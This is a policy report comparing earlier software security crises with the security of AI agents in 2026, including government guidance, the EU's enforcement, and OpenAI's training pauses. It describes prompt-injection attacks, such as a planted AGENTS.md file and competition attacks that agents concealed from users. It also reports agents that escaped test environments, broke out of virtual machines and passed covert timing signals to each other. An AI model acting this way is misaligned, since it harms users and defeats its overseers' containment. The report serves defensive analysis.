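On July 16, 2003, Microsoft announced the flaw that Blaster would later exploit. The same day, the network company Cisco announced another flaw, which let an intruder shut down its routers. Cisco made about 82 percent of the routers that carry internet traffic. It had warned the US government in advance, and the White House budget office told federal agencies to report by July 24 on whether they had patched. When somebody posted attack code online, the office moved the deadline up to July 22. Dacey reports that by September 5, CERT had heard of attempts to exploit the Cisco flaw but of no successful attack.

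This looks like a success, but there is no way to be sure. Attackers may have had little interest in the flaw, because shutting down routers also cuts off the routes they use. Successful prevention always leaves this doubt, because the harm that would have proved the effort necessary never occurs.

The same argument took place on a far larger scale over the year 2000 problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits to save space. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 99 in 1999 and get 34, but in 2000 it would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Banks, power companies and governments spent years finding and repairing such code. The US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion. American bank regulators set deadlines for testing, and many companies froze all other changes to their systems towards the end of 1999. When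 the date came, failures were scattered and mostly minor.

Critics such as the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money spent on fixing the Y2K bug had been wasted. Countries and small businesses that had done little seemed to get through almost as easily as those that had done a lot, and could repair the few failures as they occurred. Defenders replied that tests had found real faults in payroll and banking systems, that late starters benefited from software others had already repaired, and that many of them relied less on old computers.

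Companies found real faults in testing, so some of the work was necessary. But if all of it had been necessary, the places that skipped it should have suffered more than they did. Waiting for a failure and then repairing it was probably cheaper for a small firm whose invoices might show the wrong year, but it would have been reckless for a bank.

The date problem was also easier to act on early. Everybody knew the deadline, so no manager could put the work off indefinitely, and no opponent would change tactics after the repairs. The worms and SQL injection had neither advantage, which may be why so few people acted in advance.

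### What urgency consisted of

People in all these cases said they took security seriously, so what they gave up for it better shows how much it mattered to them. Their responses involved five kinds of commitment, most of which came only after serious losses.

| Commitment | Example | Before or after large losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | More than $200 million for Windows security in 2002 | After |
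| | About $100 billion for year 2000 repairs in the US | Before |
| Stopped feature work | 8,500 Windows engineers for ten weeks in 2002 | After |
| | Freezes on other changes in late 1999 | Before |
| New institutions | CERT in November 1988 | After a disruptive but fairly cheap worm |
| | OWASP in 2001 | Before the peak of SQL injection |
| Binding rules | Microsoft's mandatory security process, about 2005 | After |
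| | Testing deadlines for US banks before 2000 | Before |
| Safer defaults | Services switched off in Windows Server 2003 | After |
| | Web frameworks that separate input from commands | After a decade of data leaks |

New institutions came fastest. DARPA founded CERT within about two weeks of an incident that caused modest losses, at a cost of five salaries. So a frightening event can be enough to prompt a response if the response is cheap. But CERT couldn't make anyone install a patch, and the number of incidents reported to it rose from just under 10,000 in 1999 to about 82,000 in 2002. Some of that rise must have come from a bigger internet and better reporting.

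Stopping feature work is the hardest commitment to fake, because customers notice when a product is late. The halts also depended heavily on one person. Lipner and Howard write that they would have been much more difficult without active support from the top of the company.

Binding rules contributed least to the fight against the worms. In 1989 GAO found no federal law aimed specifically at computer viruses, and in 2003 the strongest government orders in Dacey's account applied only to federal agencies. Microsoft's mandatory process bound only its own staff. A California law that took effect in July 2003 made losses harder to hide by requiring companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal data, but it didn't regulate how the companies wrote their software.

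Safer defaults arrived late in both the Windows and the website cases, but they probably did the most lasting good. They reached people who had never heard of the flaw. They were slow because developers had to build a new product and customers then had to replace the old one. A company that promises safer defaults today should expect to wait a year or more for the first results, and much longer for the old versions to disappear.

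## How are governments and companies responding so far?

Governments have responded to the security risks of AI agents mainly with voluntary guidance. OpenAI went further by temporarily stopping training of its most capable models, but to contain its own agents, not to protect its customers' agents from attackers. Earlier security crises suggest five signs of how serious a response is: money and staff, pauses in feature work, new institutions, binding rules and safer defaults.

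### Advice from six security agencies

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. All six belong to countries in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. They sort the dangers of agents into five kinds:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its work needs, or somebody steals its identity.
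- **Design and configuration:** a company sets the agent up badly, for example by adding an outside component without checking it.
- **Behaviour:** the agent does something its owner didn't intend. If its job is to keep a server running, it might turn off security updates because they require a restart.
- **Structure:** a fault spreads between agents and tools that depend on each other.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent or decision caused a mistake.

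The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They recommend first asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, then extending an agent's freedom in stages. Until standards and tests improve, they want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

Taken literally, this advice rules out the sales manager's assistant, which reads her whole mailbox and can open every price list she can. Many organisations had already put agents to riskier uses. According to the same guidance, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

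The guidance is advisory, with no deadline or penalty. This puts the agencies in about the same position as CERT in 1988, when it could recommend repairs but not order them.

### What the United States asked, and what it was told

The US government started by asking for information. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request covered hostile data such as injected text, models with planted backdoors, and models that do harm without any attacker. It excluded chatbots and the use of agents to attack other people's systems.

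By March, NIST had received more than 80 substantive replies to its request for information on AI agent security, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*. Anthropic called the questions "urgent" in its reply. NIST published a summary in May, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these are holding back adoption. They also thought that the basic principles of security still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to explain how to put the principles into practice, help organisations share information and promote standards.

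The Technology Policy Institute reports that the most common request, made by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was for NIST to extend its existing standards instead of building a new system. Trade associations wanted the guidance to stay voluntary, and one that represents app makers warned that rules written for huge companies could shut out small developers. Companies can be expected to prefer voluntary guidance. Their views on the technology carry more weight because some of those views go against the interests of firms that sell models. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, argued that an agent needs at least one fixed check outside the model.

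### Standards still in preparation

NIST is working on two sets of standards for agents, and neither is finished.

The first adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies must apply to their own systems. An "overlay" selects the controls that matter for a particular use and explains how to apply them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025, but by late October 2026 the project had produced an annotated outline for only one overlay, which covers predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. NIST most recently changed the project's name, because an executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

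The second concerns identity. Agents often work under a user's login or a shared key, so a company can't tell afterwards who or what acted. In October 2026 NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary access that is easy to revoke. It should not be able to alter the record of its actions. Under these principles the sales manager's assistant would have its own account, so the mail server's records would show that the assistant, not the manager, sent the price list.

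The concept paper for the identity project drew more than 600 responses, which shows high interest in this work. But NIST accepts that today's technology and standards don't fully meet all ten principles, and it has yet to publish its practical guide.

This pace is normal for standards. Microsoft, which needed agreement only from its own staff, took about three years to go from the Gates memo to a mandatory security process. But agents are already in use, and a company that buys one now has to choose its security controls without an official list.

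### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding but has no separate rules for agents. Its most relevant part, Article 55, applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It requires them to assess and reduce the risks of developing those models, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

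Article 55 applies to the model's developer, so it doesn't require the sales manager's company to limit what her assistant can open. The Act also sets cybersecurity requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, but an ordinary email assistant isn't one of them. European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data secure, which would cover Hartmann's contact details but not a price list.

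The EU has had powers to enforce the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and their first test involves agents that attacked other people's systems. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had broken into outside organisations' systems. In October, the European Commission asked both developers how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how each developer had changed its risk assessments.

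The Commission received OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies on November 24. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. On December 6 the Commission was still saying publicly that it was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has not yet opened formal proceedings or found that either company broke the law. If it finds a breach, it could fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

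Enforcement is legally difficult because the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes at all. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That reading fits Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development. Enforcement is also politically difficult because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

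The Commission is examining whether developers contained their own agents. Its findings won't determine what developers owe a customer whose agent follows instructions in a stranger's email, so even a large fine would do little for the sales manager.

### Who coordinates the response to an incident?

CERT, founded after the Morris worm, has had a team for AI flaws and incidents since 2023. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, argued that the federal government also needed to be able to contain such incidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed that before releasing a powerful system, a developer would set out its reasons for believing the system doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those reasons would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours.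 The agency could then coordinate an emergency response and demand the information it needed to find the cause.

The United States has since taken a much milder step. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents escape control during training or testing. It advises developers to give agents as little access as possible and to expect them to find and exploit mistakes in whatever contains them. After an incident, developers should keep the evidence and not restart the agents until they have checked that the repairs work, for example by replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

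In the reporting process described by National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers first make any report the law requires, then voluntarily send details of the agent's behaviour to NIST and the National Security Agency. The article calls this the first government effort to advise on the risks of agents, but the Five Eyes guidance came out five months earlier. More usefully, it points out that courts, insurers and customers may come to treat voluntary practices as the measure of reasonable care, which could make ignoring them expensive.

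The practices apply to a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. A footnote excludes actions caused by prompt injection because the attacker instructed them, so the theft of the price list would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. This makes some sense, since Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST that the older definitions didn't fit an agent that does harm with access it is allowed to have. The new definition covers that case and leaves attacks to the existing system.

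The two kinds of incident are hard to tell apart at first. On the day of the theft, the company would know only that its assistant had sent out the price list. It would have to find the attacker's email before it could tell which kind it was.

Parnes (2026), who works for a security vendor, argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices do tell developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with them. But the practices are voluntary, so victims cannot insist on this.

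Responsibility for handling incidents is spread over several bodies. American developers can report escaped agents to two agencies, and the EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Conventional flaws in agent products, such as EchoLeak, go through the same cataloguing system as other software bugs. CERT can coordinate warnings about wording that fools many companies' assistants, and in April 2025 it published a note about jailbreaks that worked on AI services from several companies. Governments haven't created a separate body for attacks on agents. Some of those who replied to NIST asked for a public database of AI vulnerabilities, which would make warnings like CERT's easier to find.

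The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within ordinary cybersecurity, so they would probably see no need for a separate AI response team. Their approach suits stolen keys and poisoned packages, which existing response teams understand. It suits prompt injection less well, because the fix may involve retraining a model that only its developer can change.

### OpenAI stops training

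OpenAI's pauses are the closest recent parallel to Microsoft's halt in 2002. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. A longer list of changes followed the next pause, in September.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), an OpenAI model in training exploited a wrong setting on September 20, reached the internet and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models until October 1 and now trains them without live internet access. It built an "offline world" of stored web pages where they can practise browsing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

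OpenAI also had teams of agents try to break out of the new environment. After the summer's incidents, it had cut most of the environment's outside connections but kept a few services, such as logging and identity checks. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. They also escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them. Some passed messages to each other by changing data in a processor's short-term memory and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and told the affected vendors.

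OpenAI introduced further rules in November. A model now has to pass one safety review before OpenAI's staff can use it for practical work and another before the public can use it, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order.

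OpenAI admits that these steps slow its releases. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet would be worth the trouble for a company acting alone. But OpenAI was not entirely alone, because Anthropic had begun to restrict internet access for its newest models two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy.

The pauses have two weaknesses, though, as evidence of urgency about agent security. First, the September pause lasted eleven days, compared with ten weeks for Windows, and OpenAI kept releasing products, with GPT-6 Sol in October and a wider launch of its personal agents in December. Second, both pauses stopped training, whereas Microsoft stopped work on the product its customers were using. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* stresses that these research settings differ from those in which customers use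 its models. A sealed training environment doesn't stop a stranger's email from misleading an agent already at work in somebody's mailbox.

OpenAI also set the new rules itself, so it can relax them. It plans to restore internet access once its safeguards justify doing so, but Engadget notes that it hasn't said what safeguards would be enough.

The cost of these efforts is hard to estimate. Business Standard reports that OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power in its search for weaknesses, but gives no dollar figure to compare with the $200 million Microsoft spent on Windows security in 2002.

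### Do agents now ship with narrower access?

Agent developers have produced many safer settings, but users often have to find them and switch them on.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) describes how the Forum's members and other developers now secure agents. Some let users grant an agent access to a tool for one task, or to sensitive information only once. Some offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent browses without the user's accounts and so has less to leak. Others keep directories of connectors they have checked, although users can still add connectors from elsewhere.

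The brief endorses least privilege but doesn't call for it everywhere. It says that denying an agent one part of the lethal trifecta "may be beneficial" for riskier uses, and leaves companies to weigh that against convenience. It also treats security as a responsibility shared by developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool makers, and users. This fairly describes who controls what, but it gives part of the job to people like the sales manager, who has no easy way to judge what her assistant might do with access to a whole mailbox.

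The Forum acknowledges in its brief that developers lack standard tests for many of the attacks, and that nobody has worked out how to give an agent access for one task and withdraw it afterwards without making recurring tasks tedious. It also acknowledges that approval requests may create only an illusion of oversight if users click through them.

Products differ in how they restrict agents. By default, Claude still asks before it sends mail from a Gmail account, and Google's Chrome limits its agent to websites relevant to the task. But developers still have to switch on Microsoft's FIDES. Claude Code's change from user approval to approval by a classifier may well make it safer, but it doesn't reduce what the agent can access.

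These defaults limit what an agent may do without a check more than what it may read. An assistant that asks before sending each message can still have access to the whole mailbox, so a user who carelessly approves one message could send out the price list.

### What organisations do with their agents

Organisations can restrict an agent even if its maker doesn't. Most of the large US companies in the PYMNTS study restrict their agents' independence, but this doesn't show how much the agents can read or whether anyone monitors them.

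Dataiku's survey of 685 chief information officers found that few could contain a problem agent quickly. This is more relevant to monitoring, but an organisation that is slow to contain an agent may still be monitoring it. Neither survey measures what share of organisations using agents both limit the agents' access and monitor what they do.

NIST's consultation asked how widely developers and users of agents had adopted the existing security guidelines, but the replies can't give a reliable percentage because respondents chose whether to take part. Several respondents said that standards for logging and monitoring agents are underdeveloped, so even a careful company has no agreed method to follow.

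### The five signs in December 2026

| Sign of urgency | What exists |
|---|---|
| Money and staff | OpenAI's heavy use of computing power to test its own containment, with no published sum to compare |
| Stopped feature work | OpenAI's training pauses in August and September, while product releases continued |
| New institutions | An AI team at CERT since 2023, extra duties for existing US agencies and enforcement powers for the EU, but no separate body for attacks on agents |
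| Binding rules | EU duties for developers of the most capable models, and voluntary guidance from NIST and the Five Eyes agencies |
| Safer defaults | Approval before some actions, with most limits on access left optional |

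## Do these risks deserve the same urgency?

Governments have mostly given advice, and companies have left many of the strictest limits on agents optional. Some researchers and security specialists want a much larger effort now, before agents cause losses like those that led to the Gates memo. Their argument has four premises:

1. Agents are spreading faster than the protections for them.
2. Prompt injection, the central flaw, has no known complete fix.
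3. Agents have enough access to do serious harm.
4. Adding security later costs more than building it in.

Nobody makes the argument in exactly this form. Nichols and colleagues stress how fast agents are spreading and how much effort early work would save. David C stresses that no fix exists and fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused. Steve Newman, who compares agents with Windows 95 in a 2025 essay for Second Thoughts, argues that they are heading for widespread use without a secure design. In *The Next Great Cybersecurity Threat*, Palo Alto Networks calls on developers to build in security at this early stage rather than add it after a crisis.

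These sources aren't all independent. Nicole Nichols works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and helped convene the workshop behind the 2025 report. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing AI Agents*, by a co-author of that report, warns that waiting for a complete picture "means acting too late" and adds that good products are already on sale. One of the company's two articles refers to a "crisis", while the other says that developing safeguards during adoption "isn't inherently a crisis". David C works for a government agency and has nothing to sell, so his warning deserves more weight.

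### Are agents outrunning their protections?

Nichols and colleagues write that adoption is outpacing earlier shifts such as the internet. They cite *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), a survey of American adults about generative AI, not agents. Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that nearly 40 percent of adults under 65 had used it by August 2024. The internet had reached 20 percent after two years, and the personal computer after three. The journal version of the paper reports a share of 45 percent by late 2024, but generative AI assisted only 1 to 7 percent of all working hours.

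This survey would count somebody who only asked a chatbot for a recipe as a user, and that kind of use doesn't give an attacker access to a mailbox. Trying a chatbot was also easier than getting online in the 1990s, which usually took a computer and a phone line. The figures for agents are less dramatic. In McKinsey's survey, their use grew quickly at large organisations over the past year but not at smaller ones. The study doesn't show that agents are spreading faster than the internet did, though they may be.

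The premise requires only that protections lag behind agents, and there is better evidence for this than for that comparison. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents. Companies had released 24 of them, or given them major new agent features, in 2024 and 2025. Only four agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries.

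A company may test an agent without publishing the results, so the true gap could be smaller. The index also stops at the end of 2025, and developers have since published more results on prompt injection. But companies already sell ready-to-use agents, while Microsoft's FIDES is still experimental and optional and NIST's standards for agents are unfinished. The premise is therefore probably true in this weaker form.

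### Does a flaw without a fix call for urgency?

Newman points out that Microsoft was better placed in 1995 than agent developers are now. Researchers already knew how to design a secure operating system, so Microsoft's problem was to move its customers to one. He wrote that nobody knew how to make an AI system secure by design, even in principle. Poireault reported that, in June 2026, an OWASP researcher was still calling prompt injection unresolved.

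Newman adds in a footnote that some researchers have published secure designs for agents, but he thinks these either restrict the agent severely or make attacks harder without ruling them out. Later tests partly support him. In two of them, a design called CaMeL stopped every attack, but agents using it failed to complete most of the ordinary tasks. The lack of a fix is therefore a problem mainly for general-purpose agents that read anything and can do almost anything. A company can already make an agent much safer if its job is narrow.

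A flaw can also be permanent without being urgent. Fraud has no complete fix, and banks treat it as a continuing cost. If researchers don't know how to repair the model, spending more on it may achieve little. The lack of a known repair is a better reason for urgent work on the limits around the model, which engineers do know how to build.

### Do agents have enough access?

The sales manager's assistant could leak every contract she can open, and a hijacked agent could also do other damage. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which hijacked agents misused the ordinary tools that make them useful. They ran an attacker's code on the user's computer, copied all the user's cloud files and sent personalised phishing emails to everyone in the contact list.

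More sensitive uses are coming. Mahmood expects American intelligence teams to find it useful to give agents both classified files and material from the open internet. Such an agent would have two parts of the lethal trifecta, and a way to send data out would complete it.

Most large US companies still won't let an agent complete a task, according to the PYMNTS study. This restriction limits damage from payments or deletions more than it limits theft. To steal the price list, an attacker needs the agent to open one file and send out its contents, perhaps in the web address of an image, and an agent can do both without completing the user's task.

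At the 2025 workshop, Nichols and colleagues asked when agent security would protect more than $1 billion in value. The Binance thieves took several times that amount. Nobody outside Binance knows how much its AI tool contributed, but companies are evidently placing AI tools close to very valuable systems. The case for urgency is much weaker for the many agents that hold nothing worth stealing, such as one that answers questions from a public manual.

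### Is it cheaper to act early?

Nichols and colleagues argue that security-first design lets defenders protect themselves faster and with fewer resources. Because an attacker needs only one gap, defenders have to cover all of them, so it helps to start with fewer. The paper doesn't measure how much time or resources this saves. The long move away from Windows 95 supports the argument. The year 2000 problem is a counterexample for small firms, since many of them probably saved money by waiting for something to break.

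The same authors also give a reason to wait. They write that developers are redesigning agents so quickly that security will have to develop along with them, and some of today's security work will become obsolete.

Suppose it costs *C* to limit an agent's access today. If serious attacks come, a company that has done nothing loses *H* before it reacts, then pays *L* to rebuild the agent. Let *p* be the chance that such attacks come, and *q* the chance that today's work is useless by then. Acting early is cheaper on average if

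C < p × (1 − q) × (L + H)

Suppose that for a hypothetical company, *C* is $100,000, *L* is $300,000 and *H* is $500,000. If today's work is sure to last, the company should act once the chance of serious attacks exceeds 12.5 percent. If the work has a 50 percent chance of becoming obsolete, the threshold doubles to 25 percent. This example shows a gap in the argument, because the company should still wait if attacks are unlikely enough, even though rebuilding costs three times as much as building.

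The model also suggests which work to do first. A rule that the assistant can't send contracts to strangers will stay useful whichever AI model the assistant runs on, while a filter tuned to this year's attacks may soon be out of date. Standards for connecting agents also deserve early attention. Palo Alto Networks notes that few of the new standards had security built in from the start. Once thousands of connectors depend on a standard, tightening it will break some of them, much as closing off access in Windows 95 would have broken old programs.

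### Would ordinary security practice be enough?

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. They argue that AI systems run on software and hardware and communicate over networks like any other system, so proven principles still apply. The eleven attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues studied are good evidence for this view, because an ordinary restriction would have blocked nearly all of them. A new framework would also take years to write, and companies would have to follow it alongside the old ones.

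But the agencies don't think existing practice is sufficient. In the same guidance, they call agents harder to secure than traditional systems and describe the relevant standards as immature. Similarly, respondents to NIST most often asked for current standards to be extended, but the Technology Policy Institute found that they also treated agents as categorically different from ordinary software. Their usual reason was that agents reason unpredictably, act on someone else's authority, remember things and take many steps at machine speed.

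Companies usually check software components for malicious code, but these checks can miss malicious instructions to AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes a study of 542,207 open-source components by the security company Ox Security. None of the agent skills (packages that teach an agent a task) that Ox flagged as suspicious ran code on installation, but 26 percent contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 44 percent contained instructions to send data out. Ox sells security software, and these percentages cover only skills it had already flagged, so they don't show how common hostile skills are.

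Most people who want to adapt existing practice therefore oppose a separate regime, not urgency. NIST, for example, could assign more staff to its standards for agents without creating a new institution. Palo Alto Networks does want a separate institution and complains that there is no "AI-CERT", an international body for responding to AI attacks. CERT's AI team already does some of this work, though it is American.

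The view would count against urgency only if organisations were already adapting their practice fast enough, and Dataiku's survey suggests that many are not.

### Does the small amount of confirmed harm justify waiting?

People have warned about prompt injection since 2022, but no large loss from it has been confirmed. Newman quotes a Google security director who in 2025 called real attacks "exceedingly rare". Money spent defending against hypothetical attacks can't be spent on preventing the phishing and password theft that hurt companies every day. A security manager who set priorities by recorded losses would rank agents low.

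Newman expected this quiet period. He notes that personal computers went on sale in the late 1970s, but viruses did not become a serious problem until 10 to 15 years later. When he wrote, agents were too new and too few to be worth attacking.

The historical delays make low harm poor evidence that agents are safe, but they aren't evidence that a crisis is coming. A technology that will never have a security crisis shows just as little harm early on as one that will. Evidence of a coming crisis would have to include signs that attackers are turning to agents.

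Some evidence of real attacks has appeared since Newman wrote that he knew of none. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for prompt injection attacks on agents. In October, the security firm Forever Security described a hostile file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file looked like engineering notes and was named AGENTS.md, a name that leads coding agents to treat a file as instructions. Its instructions were to install malware and send out the tokens that keep a user signed in. The firm stopped the attack before it did serious damage, and could only guess that a website had put the file there. This is only one case, reported by the firm that found it for a customer,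 but it was an attempt on a real victim.

Some successful attacks may also go unnoticed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes. The 464 participants produced 8,648 successful attacks. In nearly all of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent both carried it out and hid it from the user in its final answer. In one scenario, a spoofed marketing email made the agent mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so a user who missed the deadline might blame herself.

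Low confirmed harm from AI agents is still a good reason not to copy Microsoft's security spending of 2002, which responded to worms that had already hit hundreds of thousands of machines. Low confirmed harm is a weaker argument against cheap steps, such as narrower default permissions, which make sense even if the chance of serious attacks is modest.

### What does caution cost?

In a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, Mahmood argues that security worries are keeping useful tools from American companies, agencies and soldiers. Agents could speed up the paperwork that delays government services, for example, but many agencies hesitate to use them. Safeguards also have running costs, because someone has to approve the agents' actions. As a company adds agents, it needs more staff to check them, or its existing staff check less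 carefully.

The harm from leaving useful agents unused is easy to overlook because nobody files an incident report for it. CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) describes two ways adoption could go wrong. Too much caution could stall it, or it could continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction.

Mahmood recommends improving security through voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents, with lighter protections where little is at stake, and research funding in the tens of millions of dollars a year. The paper also suggests that Congress could have minimum security standards imposed on all large AI developers within months. Those standards would mainly protect models from tampering during training, so they wouldn't stop a stranger's email from misleading the sales manager's assistant. But they would go further than anything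 the United States now requires of all developers.

Bad security therefore slows adoption, as caution does. But strict designs can also block legitimate work. If CaMeL's rules stop an agent from paying a genuine invoice, the company loses something even if nobody ever attacks it. Such restrictions are easier to justify for an agent with access to the company's bank account than for one that sorts newsletters.

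### Who would do the work?

Security teams have other urgent problems. On November 30, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert about AI-powered attack tools such as PentAGI and HexStrike. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that CISA thinks these tools let attackers work faster and hit more organisations, but don't change their techniques or the flaws they look for. AI is also finding large numbers of software flaws that need repair. Studying prompt injection takes time that security teams could spend repairing flaws criminals may soon exploit.

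This is probably the most practical objection for an ordinary company with a small security team. Reviewing the wording of connector descriptions would be hard to justify while a server on the public internet lacks a critical patch.

Much of the work overlaps, though. Replacing old keys, separating systems and removing unneeded access would slow down both an automated attacker and a hijacked assistant. The rest of the work falls largely on vendors, because only a model's developer can retrain it and the agent's maker chooses which permissions are on by default. If OpenAI or Microsoft narrows a default, the change protects thousands of customers without taking any of their security teams' time. The shortage of defenders is therefore a reason for vendors to take on most of the burden now.

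### Should some agents not exist at all?

Some critics argue that more effort on security isn't enough. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides AI systems into five levels by how much control people give up. At the fourth level, people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how. At the fifth, the model also writes and runs new code. The researchers find many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit at the fifth level, and argue that developers should not build systems that reach it.

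Their security argument is that at the first four levels a developer controls the code the agent can use, and so can block a dangerous route, for instance by cutting off communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code may create a route the developer never thought of. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments in 2026 make this worry more concrete than it was when the paper came out.

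The proposed line doesn't match the risk of prompt injection well. The sales manager's assistant is at the fourth level, and an attacker can steal the price list through it without any new code. Coding agents do write and run code, and developers find that useful. The paper's definition covers only systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent in a secure sandbox might still be acceptable. The dispute is then about whether the sandbox works, which is the engineering problem that supporters of urgency want to solve.

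Mitchell and colleagues also rely heavily on human control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. Someone who approves an agent's command often has only the agent's request to judge it by. The paid testers in Anthropic's study let most dangerous commands through. Human control will help only if the person has independent information and few enough decisions to take each one seriously.

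A milder version of their view has official support. David C and the Five Eyes agencies would rule out some risky uses now, but would not permanently ban a whole kind of agent.

### How close is the historical comparison?

| | Windows servers, 2001 to 2003 | Websites open to SQL injection | Agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a complete fix? | Yes, a patch for each flaw | Yes, parameterised queries | No, only limits around the model |
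| Who had to apply the remedy? | Each server's owner | Each site's programmers | Mostly the vendor, if it hosts the agent |
| How fast could it reach users? | Weeks to years | Years | Possibly hours, once it exists |
| What did the targets share? | The same Microsoft program | The same mistake in separate code | Often one of a few models, with different tools and limits |
| Could attacks spread by themselves? | Yes, in minutes | Not usually | In demonstrations |
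| Were there large confirmed losses? | Yes | Yes, after about a decade | None from prompt injection alone |

Hosted agents have one big advantage over the servers of 2003, which is that the vendor can fix them itself. Slammer spread because thousands of owners hadn't installed a patch, whereas Microsoft could fix EchoLeak on its own servers. A vendor could probably block a known attack on a hosted agent within hours. With OpenClaw or an open-weight model that a company runs itself, somebody still has to install the update.

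The vendor also needs a fix to deliver. Microsoft's patch stopped every worm that used the same flaw, however it was written, but a vendor that blocks one malicious email may have to start again when the attacker rewrites it. With EchoLeak, the delay came from finding the fix, not delivering it. With the AGENTS.md file, Forever Security found nothing to patch, because the agents were following instruction files as their makers intended. A vendor could still change that behaviour, for example by making agents ignore such files in the Downloads folder, but users who rely on the files might object.

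Agents' reliance on the same few models is a security disadvantage. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index used GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A similar dependence on Unix helped the Morris worm spread, and one effective prompt injection might likewise work on many agents.

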